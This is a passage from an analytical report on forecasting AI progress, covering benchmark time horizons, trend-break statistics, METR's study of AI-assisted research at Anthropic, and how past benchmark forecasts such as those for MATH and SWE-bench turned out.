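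Averages like these also combine very different kinds of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that between August and October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks in building research infrastructure. In OpenAI's own breakdown, the success rate for launching training runs was 35%.

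Agents therefore don't always do best where success is easiest to check. Much of the code for serving models to users can be tested automatically, yet agents succeeded at only 25% of that work, far below their success rate on communication tasks. Communication tasks may be shorter, or the classifier may be more lenient with them. Even so, performance is hard to predict from verifiability alone.

The evidence on work that depends most on judgement is mainly the opinions of OpenAI's researchers. The Russian technology site iXBT reports some of their answers in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people. Researchers in safety and in the later stages of training credited people with all of these ideas, but some pretraining specialists had developed ideas with Codex,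 OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ones. The researchers believed they were still better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging code, data and scientific writing, though one was not at all sure this advantage would last.

### How far real work lags behind the benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google, which published its chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. The past relation between ECI scores, which measure general capability, and METR's horizons would predict about 9 hours for OpenAI (33 times longer) and 6 hours for Google (41 times longer).

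A constant 33-fold gap would only delay the trend, by about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. Naam bases his claim that the gap is widening on OpenAI's 80% horizon, which he finds grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If he is right, the software trend can't be used to predict even the rate of improvement. Google published results for only one period, so its data can't show whether the gap is widening.

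Part of the gap may come from differences in who is assumed to do the task. METR measures how long a task takes a skilled professional who is new to the project, while someone who knows the code may need only a tenth of the time, as Naam acknowledges. If OpenAI's estimates assume its own experts, correcting for this could reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold, or less than two doublings. But tenfold is the largest correction in the range, and a constant correction would not explain slower growth.

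The benchmark figures are uncertain too. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Naam's comparison uses a prediction of 9 hours, but the longest 80% horizon he gives from METR's chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. He therefore has to assume that the relation between general capability and horizons continues beyond METR's measurements.

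The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to requests that no agent could complete, such as those with missing information or broken tools. If such requests make up a share $u$ of the work, the observed success rate is

$$p_{\text{observed}} = (1-u)\,p_{\text{feasible}}$$

If 10% of the tasks are infeasible ($u$ = 10%), an observed success rate of 80% corresponds to 89% on the feasible tasks. If the curve is as flat as the one estimated for October, the 80% horizon for feasible tasks is almost three times longer than the observed one. If $u$ is above 20%, there is no observed 80% horizon. Naam adjusted OpenAI's data for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and tool errors, and says the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much. The size of the gap still depends on how common he assumes these problems are.

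Progress could look slower than it is if people start delegating harder work. OpenAI's September post reports that researchers increasingly gave agents longer and higher-level tasks. Suppose an agent's success rate rises from 50% to 70% on routine requests and from 20% to 40% on vague ones. If vague requests also grow from one-fifth to three-fifths of the work, the overall success rate rises only from 44% to 52%, even though the agent improved by 20 points on both kinds.

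But the mix can change in the opposite direction. The same post describes notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs, which had the highest success rates in the November data, at 72% and 79%. More of this work would make agents appear to improve faster than they did. OpenAI warns that its results may partly reflect changes in what staff delegate. To separate the two effects, it would have to give older and newer models the same real requests.

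Naam's evidence for slow growth is more striking when compared with METR's tasks. The 80% horizons at OpenAI and Google both lie between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found that the difficulty of METR's tasks barely changes with length in this range, so a small gain in ability should lengthen the horizons quickly. If OpenAI's horizon has grown slowly there, either its agents have improved very little or difficulty depends on task length differently in its work. The second explanation seems more likely, because success on tasks of several hours rose sharply.

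Naam's case is therefore much stronger for the level of performance than for the rate of improvement. If the benchmark horizon doubled every four months, the gap between the benchmark trend and OpenAI's work grew by a factor of about 2.6 between March and October at 80% success, but by a factor of less than 1.3 at 50% success. Agents can also do more than their measured horizons suggest when they have a very clear specification. They have built a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months.

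### Doubts about the benchmark trend

Comparisons with real work also assume that METR has measured the software trend correctly, which Witkin disputes. HCAST supplied 97 of the original 170 tasks, and about a third of the tasks in HCAST have public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families that METR used. Of these, eleven had public solutions and another ten had public tasks. Models could therefore have memorised some answers. If newer models have memorised more, the trend would look steeper than it is.

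Witkin also criticises how METR measured human times. METR based them on 286 successful attempts at the 97 tasks, about three per task, by engineers mostly from its staff's professional networks. It paid them by the hour, which Witkin says rewarded slow work. But it also offered large bonuses for finishing quickly and successfully, so we can't tell from the pay alone whether the times are too long.

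Thomas Kwa's defence is that the doubling time doesn't depend much on such errors, because METR's tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000. Suppose that people were twice as slow as they should have been on the longest tasks and took the right time on the shortest, with the error growing steadily in between. The true range would then be 5,000-fold. The doubling time would change by a factor of

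$$\frac{\ln 10{,}000}{\ln 5{,}000} \approx 1.08$$

so it would be only 8% longer. This is a good answer for the trend since 2019, but a weaker one for the recent acceleration, which depends mostly on the longest tasks. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. If its estimates for those tasks are too long, the recent growth in horizons is partly an error.

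The choice of tasks also affected the measured rate. Switching to the larger suite shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. The much longer and more open-ended tasks in the November update could change the measured rate again, even if the models had improved at the same rate as before.

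## How forecasters detect and model a change of method

When AI scores start rising faster, forecasters have to work out whether the trend has really changed and how long the new rate will last. A new method may bring fast progress only while developers scale it up, but a lasting improvement in how they do research could keep the faster rate going. Both could produce the same scores for a year or more.

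### Finding a break in the trend

The usual tool is a breakpoint regression, which fits two straight lines that meet at a date $\tau$:

$$y = a + s\,t + \Delta \cdot \max(0,\ t - \tau)$$

Here $y$ is the score, $t$ is the release date, $s$ is the slope before the break and $\Delta$ is the change in slope. For each candidate date $\tau$, the forecaster finds the $a$, $s$ and $\Delta$ that minimize the total squared error. The date with the smallest error is the estimated break.

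A line with a break always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has two more numbers to adjust. Forecasters therefore penalise the extra numbers, often with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). With 20 models, forecasters using this criterion accept a break only if it reduces the total squared error by at least 26%.

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI applied a breakpoint analysis to the ECI, its index of general capability. Using data up to December 2025, it found that the best score had risen about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Ho and colleagues got almost the same result on their original scale, where the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, also in April 2024. The two results are not independent, because both use Epoch AI's collection of benchmark scores.

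April 2024 is about five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, but reasoning could still be the main cause. If reasoning raised scores in a single jump, the best fit with two connected lines can't reproduce that jump and may start the steeper line too early.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allows for such a jump. It compares eight kinds of curve, including a single straight line, a line with a break, an exponential, and two separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the models released up to a given date and measured its error in predicting those released over the next six months. It then added one more model and repeated the test.

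Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on three of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times faster than non-reasoning models. But several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate precisely. The two lines also benefit from hindsight, because nobody in early 2024 could have drawn a line for reasoning models.

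The fourth measure, based on the unusual machine-learning problems in WeirdML, showed no acceleration, since a single straight line fitted it best. In WeirdML, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If so, a change of method can speed up progress on most programming benchmarks without affecting another kind of programming task. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

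### How soon an acceleration shows

Suppose the ECI's growth rises from 8 to 15 points a year. After three months, the best score is only 1.75 points above the old trend, and after a year it is 7 points above. If individual models typically differ from the trend by 2 points, the first few releases after the break will look normal.

Ho and colleagues tested how soon their method would detect an acceleration in simulated data. They invented models whose capability rose steadily until the start of 2027 and then rose two, four or eight times faster. They gave each model noisy scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks. Then they estimated capabilities from the scores, fitted a line with a break to the leading models, and counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the two slopes passed a threshold.

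With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months. That is faster than the ECI example suggests, because the simulated acceleration is larger compared with the noise. If the rate rises from 0.55 to 1.1 units a year, the new trend is 0.14 units above the old one after three months, nearly three times the paper's example scatter of 0.05 units. In the ECI example, the gap after three months is smaller than the scatter. Noise also mattered most in the simulations, where raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

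The method also raised many false alarms. When the simulated trend never changed, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in the worst conditions. If a real acceleration happened in one of every ten periods a forecaster checked, and the method never missed one, only 23% of its alarms would be real ($0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.38)$). Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. They set the threshold at a doubling, so the method would not have flagged the actual break in 2024, when the rate rose 1.95-fold.

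### The choice of window

Forecasters often skip the search for a break and fit a single line to recent data. The result then depends on where they start. In January 2026, METR published doubling times for its horizons with three starting dates:

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 13-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 48-fold |
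| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 290-fold |

All three rows describe the same tasks and the same measurements, yet their two-year forecasts differ by a factor of more than 20. If the rate changed in 2024, the longest window averages the old rate with the new one and will be too slow. The shortest window avoids this problem but has far fewer models. For $n$ models spread evenly over $T$ years, with a typical scatter of $v$ around the line, the standard error of the slope is roughly

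$$\frac{v}{T}\sqrt{\frac{12}{n}}$$

With six leading models a year and a scatter of 2 ECI points, the error in the measured rate is about 2.8 points a year after one year of data and 1 point a year after two. A forecaster who measured 15 points a year from one year of data could not rule out 10 or 20. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January update, notes that METR's first suggestion of a faster trend in 2024 relied on only six models.

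A single new model changes the estimated trend very little. If 13 models cover two years and the last one is 5 points above the trend line, it raises the slope by only about 1 point a year. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did much better than expected on the company's own version of the ECI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd warned that this might be a fluke and that one result would hardly affect the best estimate of the trend.

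### A base model multiplied by reasoning

A fitted break gives the new rate but no reason for it to last or to end. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, tried to supply a reason by splitting METR's time horizon into two parts, one for the base model and one for reasoning. For a reasoning model released on date $d$, the horizon is

$$h(d) = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

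$$b(d) = \sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2), \qquad r(d) = \sigma(\theta_1 d + \theta_2)$$

The base model's contribution $b$ and reasoning's contribution $r$ both follow S-shaped curves, which rise almost exponentially at first and later level off. The constant $\gamma_1$ sets the scale, and $\gamma_2$ sets how much reasoning can add. The expression in brackets is 1 for a model without reasoning.

If $\gamma_2$ is 9, reasoning eventually multiplies the horizon by 10, which is 3.3 doublings. These add to the base model's progress, so the trend speeds up while $r$ is rising and slows down afterwards. The same equation could describe another task family with a different $\gamma_2$. If $\gamma_2$ were 1 for bookkeeping, reasoning could at most double the horizon there, and a forecaster who copied the software trend would predict a horizon five times too long.

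Ge and colleagues also prove a more general result about several technologies whose S-curves have evenly spaced midpoints. The product of these curves grows exponentially before the first midpoint, more slowly as one curve after another levels off, and hardly at all after the last. A long run of fast progress can therefore come from separate inventions whose gains each level off, and it continues only if new inventions arrive.

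They fitted the model to METR's results for 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They also tried exponentials and flexible curves called splines in place of the S-curves, and a single S-curve for the whole horizon.

| Curve | Mean squared error on the same data |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, S-curves | 204 |
| METR's single exponential | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, splines | 512 |
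| Base and reasoning, exponentials | 2,875 |

In the two-part model with S-curves, the base model's growth passed its midpoint on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was due to reach its midpoint on 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. The single S-curve had already passed its midpoint, on 6 June 2025.

The errors in the table are a poor guide to which curve is right. They are measured in minutes, so they depend mostly on the newest models. A 10% error on GPT-5's 137-minute horizon adds about 190 to the squared error, while overestimating a 30-second horizon tenfold adds only about 20. METR's fit minimises proportional errors, so it gives the early models as much weight as the newest. The two-part model also has six adjustable numbers, while METR's line has two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and they also acknowledge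 that they tested every curve on the data they had used to fit it.

The data also can't separate the two parts reliably. Nearly all the leading models after October 2024 could reason, so their horizons show only the product of $b$ and $r$. If base models levelled off while reasoning improved quickly, the horizons would be much the same as if base models kept improving while reasoning improved more slowly. The estimated midpoint of November 2024 is therefore weak evidence that base models have stopped improving.

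The later midpoint is just as uncertain, because an S-curve is almost identical to an exponential well before its midpoint. Three units before the midpoint, for example, the S-curve $\sigma(-3)$ is 0.047 and the exponential $e^{-3}$ is 0.050. Early data could therefore fit a midpoint next year, in ten years or never.

The single S-curve makes a more definite prediction, a ceiling of at most about five hours. This follows because an S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, this one fits METR's horizons closely, and GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes two months after the midpoint. Fox later gave the longest horizon as 12 hours in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. METR's enlarged task suite had raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%, but dividing 12 hours by 1.55 still gives almost 8 hours. This is evidence against an early ceiling, but not against the two-part model, whose forecast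 had not yet diverged from METR's.

Ge and colleagues say they wanted to offer a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not a rigorous forecast. In their model, growth levels off unless developers find another invention as useful as reasoning, and the existing scores contain no information about whether they will.

### Temporary and lasting accelerations

*METR Time Horizons* makes a less pessimistic case for a slowdown. It predicts that horizons will keep growing quickly until reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of compute spending, and that growth will then return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

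The argument depends on how small that share was at the start. Suppose a company's total compute grows fourfold a year and reinforcement learning uses 1% of it. If the company increases the compute for reinforcement learning 20-fold a year, the share rises to 5% after one year and 25% after two, and reaches 100% before the end of the third. From then on, the compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total, which is fourfold a year. If each tenfold increase in that compute adds the same amount to capability, reinforcement learning's contribution to yearly progress falls by more than half.

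The next table compares this temporary boost with the other possibilities. Every curve starts from a horizon of 5 hours, and the doubling times, 196 and 89 days, come from METR's longest and shortest windows.

| Model of the trend | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Single exponential, 196 days | 18 hours | 66 hours |
| Lasting change of slope, 89 days | 86 hours | 1,470 hours |
| Boost that ends after one year | 86 hours | 310 hours |
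| S-curve now at its midpoint | Under 10 hours | Under 10 hours |

The temporary boost and the lasting change are identical for the first year, so even perfect measurements of the horizon couldn't distinguish them, but data on the causes could. For example, if a company disclosed that reinforcement learning already used half its compute, a lasting boost from that source would be unlikely.

The measurements are also imprecise. After three months, the two exponentials in the table have reached 6.9 and 10.2 hours, a gap much smaller than METR's interval for a single model, Claude Opus 4.5, which ran from under 2 hours to over 20. Fox adds that the longer tasks METR needs for the best models are increasingly expensive to build and check. Forecasters may therefore lose this way of measuring progress just as the competing forecasts begin to diverge.

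### Limits that hold and limits that move

A change of method is easier to recognise when compute stays the same, because any improvement must then come from something else. Zhang and colleagues used this idea in their study of the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. They estimated that limit $q$ for each benchmark with an S-curve in the logarithm of pretraining compute $z$:

$$q(z) = y_0 + L\,\sigma(a + \beta z)$$

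They divided openly available models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted the curve to one period, and counted how many models in the next period exceeded it. They compared models only within the range of compute that both periods covered, so they tested whether the limit holds over time, not whether it extends to larger models.

If the limit still holds, about 4 of every 200 new models should exceed it. If 20 do, developers have probably found a better way to use the same compute. Forecasters can use this count to detect a change of method on each benchmark separately, without modeling why the scores rose.

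| Benchmark | What it mainly tests | Limit at $10^{24}$ operations | Over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge in many subjects | 56% | Stable |
| GPQA | Difficult science questions | 42% | Stable |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied reasoning tasks | 70% | Stable |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Stable |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | Some drift |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% | Clear drift |

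"Stable" still allows a deviation of 2 percentage points, so up to 4% of new models could exceed the limit, twice the expected share.

The stable benchmarks include two tests of reasoning, so the difference between knowledge and reasoning can't fully explain which limits move. How the models answer may matter as well. If a test compares the probabilities that a model gives to the available options, the model can't write out its steps, so better written reasoning won't show in the score.

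Zhang and colleagues found much the same pattern in about 2,400 more models, some released as late as March 2026. On MATH Level 5, scores had risen mainly among models with the most pretraining compute. A forecaster who measured the new method's benefit on small models would therefore have underestimated it for large ones.

The approach counts only pretraining compute, so a company that spends far more on reinforcement learning or on longer answers will exceed the old limit even if its methods are no more efficient. A moving limit shows that pretraining compute no longer predicts the best scores on that benchmark, but the cause could be a better method or higher spending outside pretraining.

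### Finetuning as an early warning

These methods detect a change after scores have risen. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) looked for an earlier sign, while every available model still scored close to chance. They found that finetuning on examples of the task makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. With more examples, it appeared in even weaker models.

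They described the start of an ability with a line that is flat and then rises:

$$\text{performance} = A \cdot \max(E - L,\ 0) + B$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss, $B$ is the score from guessing, and $E$ is the loss below which the score starts to rise. Suppose $E$ is 1.8 for models that see only a few examples in the prompt. A model with a loss of 2.0 then appears to have no ability. If finetuning moves $E$ to 2.1, the same model scores above chance.

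Snell and colleagues finetuned models on different numbers of examples $D$ and fitted a curve to the way $E$ moved:

$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, to predict how good a model must be before it can do the task without finetuning.

The test used partly trained versions of OpenLLaMA, an open model with 3, 7 or 13 billion parameters. The tasks were GSM8K's school mathematics, MMLU's exam questions, CommonsenseQA, and CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical. Larger models were already known to do all four. On each task, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true loss. In some cases, the method predicted accurately from models trained with only a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear.

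If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, that gives at most a year's warning. The method predicts where improvement starts, but it doesn't predict how fast improvement continues or where it stops. It also needs examples for finetuning, though the most informative runs, in which the ability is just beginning to show, often used only a few hundred.

Snell and colleagues' finetuning approach can use bookkeeping examples to forecast bookkeeping, so it doesn't require the assumption that progress in software carries over. But it only predicts when larger models will manage a task with ordinary prompting. Snell and colleagues did not test whether finetuning can reveal the effect of a method that nobody has tried yet, such as reasoning before o1.

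### METR's study of Anthropic

AI may now be changing the rate of AI progress by helping to build its successors. The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small METR team examined Anthropic's internal scores, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

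The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers the uncertainty within one analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. The comparison also depends on the earlier period, and Infobae reports METR's caveat that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

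The result also depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate before and after. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published with Haiku 5.5, to 1.9. Outsiders can't test the unreleased models, so they can't check the evidence that best distinguishes a jump from a lasting change of slope.

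METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. If the contributions are additive, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before. Employees gave much higher estimates in informal Slack polls, reporting that they were about 12 times as productive with the best internal model. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

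Higher spending could also explain faster progress. A company that hires more researchers, buys more training data and runs more experiments should improve its models faster even if AI does none of the work. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but compute is only one of the inputs a company can increase. If the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of total research effort, a 1.9-fold acceleration would require 3.6 times as much effort, and the benchmark scores would be the same whether people or AI supplied it.

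METR's 80% allows for some contribution from other factors, and Lorica reports that these probably mattered more in late 2025. But if AI use and spending both rose over the same year, comparing Anthropic before and after can't easily separate their effects. The attribution therefore depends heavily on METR's judgement of the internal evidence.

METR states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on the redacted evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that revealing exactly what drives the acceleration would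 expose commercial secrets and help other developers go faster.

Forecasters need to know why progress accelerated to judge whether it will also accelerate on other tasks. If the acceleration comes mainly from better training on tasks that a program can check, bookkeeping may benefit little. If AI is speeding up research of every kind, including work on tasks that are hard to score, the faster rate is more likely to carry over to other tasks.

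## How past extrapolations turned out

Several forecasts of AI progress have passed their target dates, so we can check how far off each was and whether a new solution method explains the error.

### Competition mathematics in 2022

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, and could combine trend lines with any other evidence. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared their first predictions with the results.

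| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Something Something v2 (actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the intervals had been well calibrated and the four benchmarks independent, two or more misses would happen about 5% of the time.

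The 2022 MATH score was almost as high as the 52% forecast for 2025. Steinhardt had thought even that forecast surprisingly high, because the best score in 2021 was 6.9%. He had also paid Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 score. The 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of their forecast, so low pay probably doesn't explain why the Hypermind forecast was too low.

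The timing of one paper made a large difference to the forecast's error. Google published its Minerva model on 30 June 2022, the date the forecasts were for. The best score published before then was 6.9%, so if Google had waited a day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been about 6 points too high.

### What Minerva changed

Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, describe how they built Minerva. They continued training Google's PaLM on mathematical web pages and scientific papers, and put worked solutions in the prompt so that the model would write out its steps. They had the largest model write many solutions to each problem (64 for MATH) and took the most common answer.

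| Test | PaLM, 540 billion parameters | With mathematical training | With training and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |
| Undergraduate science problems | 7.1% | 17.6% | 30.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.5% | 58.8% | 78.5% |
| Science and mathematics part of MMLU | 58.7% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

On MATH, the training added 25 points and voting added another 17. The effect of written steps is harder to isolate. PaLM's prompt probably included the same worked solutions, and if so, its 8.8% already includes any gain from the steps. But the training may have helped so much only because the model wrote out its steps, and the comparison doesn't include Minerva answering directly.

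An earlier PaLM experiment by Wei, Wang and colleagues provides the missing figure for GSM8K, where written steps added 39 points, mathematical training 2 and voting 20. Training was the largest known contribution on MATH but the smallest on GSM8K, although both tests consist of mathematics problems. Voting added a similar amount on all four tests, though the MMLU gain also includes a switch from direct answers to written steps.

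Model size explains little of the jump. PaLM's score on MATH rose only from 1.5% to 8.8% as the model grew from 8 to 540 billion parameters. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", which introduced the benchmark, had found similarly slow growth in earlier models and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms. Extending the trend in model size would have predicted PaLM's score quite well but Minerva's very badly. Even the smallest Minerva, with 8 billion parameters, reached 25.4% with voting, twice the forecast.

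Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation. Lewkowycz and colleagues took 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter version had solved with high confidence, searched for them in the mathematical web pages in its training data, and found none. Changing the wording or numbers in 20 problems also did not clearly lower accuracy.

The MMLU forecast failed for another reason. DeepMind's Chinchilla, which held the record score, was smaller than its predecessor Gopher but trained on more text. It answered the questions the same way earlier models did, so a forecast can miss by 10 points even when the solution method doesn't change.

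### Forecasting after the method was known

In July 2022, Steinhardt and his research group made their own forecasts for June 2023, which he published in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. Extending the recent rate of progress on MATH would have given 85%. Steinhardt expected progress to slow to about 60% of that rate, which gave 71%. The group also listed possible improvements to Minerva, such as better ways of choosing among its answers, and estimated how many points each might add, which also gave 71%. Steinhardt then moved his forecast slightly towards that of Metaculus, a public forecasting site.

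| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's median forecast | 73% | 82% |
| Hypermind's median in July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Result in June 2023 | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Steinhardt's forecasts were much better this time, and by his own account Metaculus did slightly better than he did. Both knew about Minerva and could consider how much further its methods would go. Two results are too few to show that this approach works in general, and Hypermind's forecasters had the same information but still missed badly on MMLU. GPT-4 set the MMLU record mainly through scale, without a new way of answering the questions.

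In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), Steinhardt also checked whether he had correctly predicted the causes of progress on MATH. He guesses that 8 points of the gain came from training GPT-4 on step-by-step solutions it had written itself, and 11 points from a larger model, more data and a better balance between the two. Less specialised mathematical training took away about a point. He had expected better selection among answers to be the biggest source of progress. It added about 10 points, but that result didn't count because it used training data the rules did not allow.

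A reader pointed out that GPT-4, with the ability to run code, reached 84.3% shortly after the deadline. Others replied that the rules excluded calculators and scripts, since many competition problems become easy if a program can try a thousand possibilities. The best score in mid-2023 was about 70%, 80% or 84%, depending on which methods were allowed. A forecaster who expects new methods also has to know which ones the rules will allow.

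In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records, predicted benchmark scores for 2024. In the first round, the superforecasters put their 95th percentile for MATH at 55%, and the actual score passed that a year early. Steinhardt attributes this to their overlooking Minerva, perhaps because they ran out of time. The specialists did better, although this may be because some had heard of Minerva before they answered. The median forecasts of the institute's more recent expert panel have also been lower than the actual benchmark results.

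### Coding agents in January 2026

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, from February 2025, is a cleaner test because it extrapolates with explicit formulas. It first predicts a model's general ability $E$ from its release date $d$, then the benchmark score $s$ from that ability:

$$E = \alpha d + \beta, \qquad s = \sigma(\gamma E + \delta)$$

Here $E$ is the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The four constants are estimated from the data. In tests on past results, predicting scores directly from the date gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. Predicting the Elo rating from the date, and then the score from the rating, reduced the error to 9.5 points. Using the first principal component of benchmark scores instead of Elo reduced it further, to 8.2, but Elo ratings were available for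 more of the leading models.

The study made separate forecasts for a plain scaffold and for the best public ones. The plain scaffold gave the model a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and stopped it after 50 messages. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the plain scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one.

| SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 | Forecast | Result |
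|---|---|---|
| Plain scaffold | 54% | About 74% |
| Optimised scaffold | 87% | About 81% |

Both results are for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Anthropic reported the higher score, and the lower one comes from the benchmark's own leaderboard, which runs every model with the same minimal scaffold. The forecast for optimised agents was about 6 points too high, and the forecast for plain agents was 20 points too low. The forecast gap between the two was 33 points, and the actual gap was about 7.

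Reasoning training probably explains much of this, because it teaches models to plan, check and retry without being prompted to by a scaffold. The study fitted its curves almost entirely to models from before o1 and warned that reasoning might make its forecasts too low. But the leaderboard's scaffold differs from the study's, and part of the 20 points may come from looser limits on the agent.

The benchmark was also faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. If no correct solution can pass those tests, a model that solved every problem correctly would score about 84%, below the forecast of 87%. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which would raise their scores. The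 forecast's error of 6 points is therefore too small to be evidence for or against the method.

The forecasts for the other two benchmarks are weaker tests. The study forecast that optimised agents would reach 90% on Cybench in December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. For RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, the interval for matching human experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is so wide that hardly any plausible outcome would fall outside it.

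### A trend fitted before coding agents

*The Customer Is the Builder* applies a similar check to METR's time horizons. It fits a trend only to leading models released before February 2025, when Anthropic previewed Claude Code, and compares the predictions with later measurements. All eight later models had longer 50% horizons than the trend predicted. The median ratio of actual to predicted horizon was 3.6, or about 1.8 doublings. At one doubling every seven months, that is about 13 months ahead of the trend.

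This test used hindsight, because the dividing date came from looking back at 2025. OpenAI had released o1 before that date, so the fitted trend already included some reasoning models, and the arrival of reasoning alone can't account for the whole error. The paper adds that the selection of models and changes in the mix of tasks may have affected the result. The eight models also don't provide eight independent tests, because they attempted the same tasks and their developers adopted similar training methods at about the same time.

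### A forecast that was too fast

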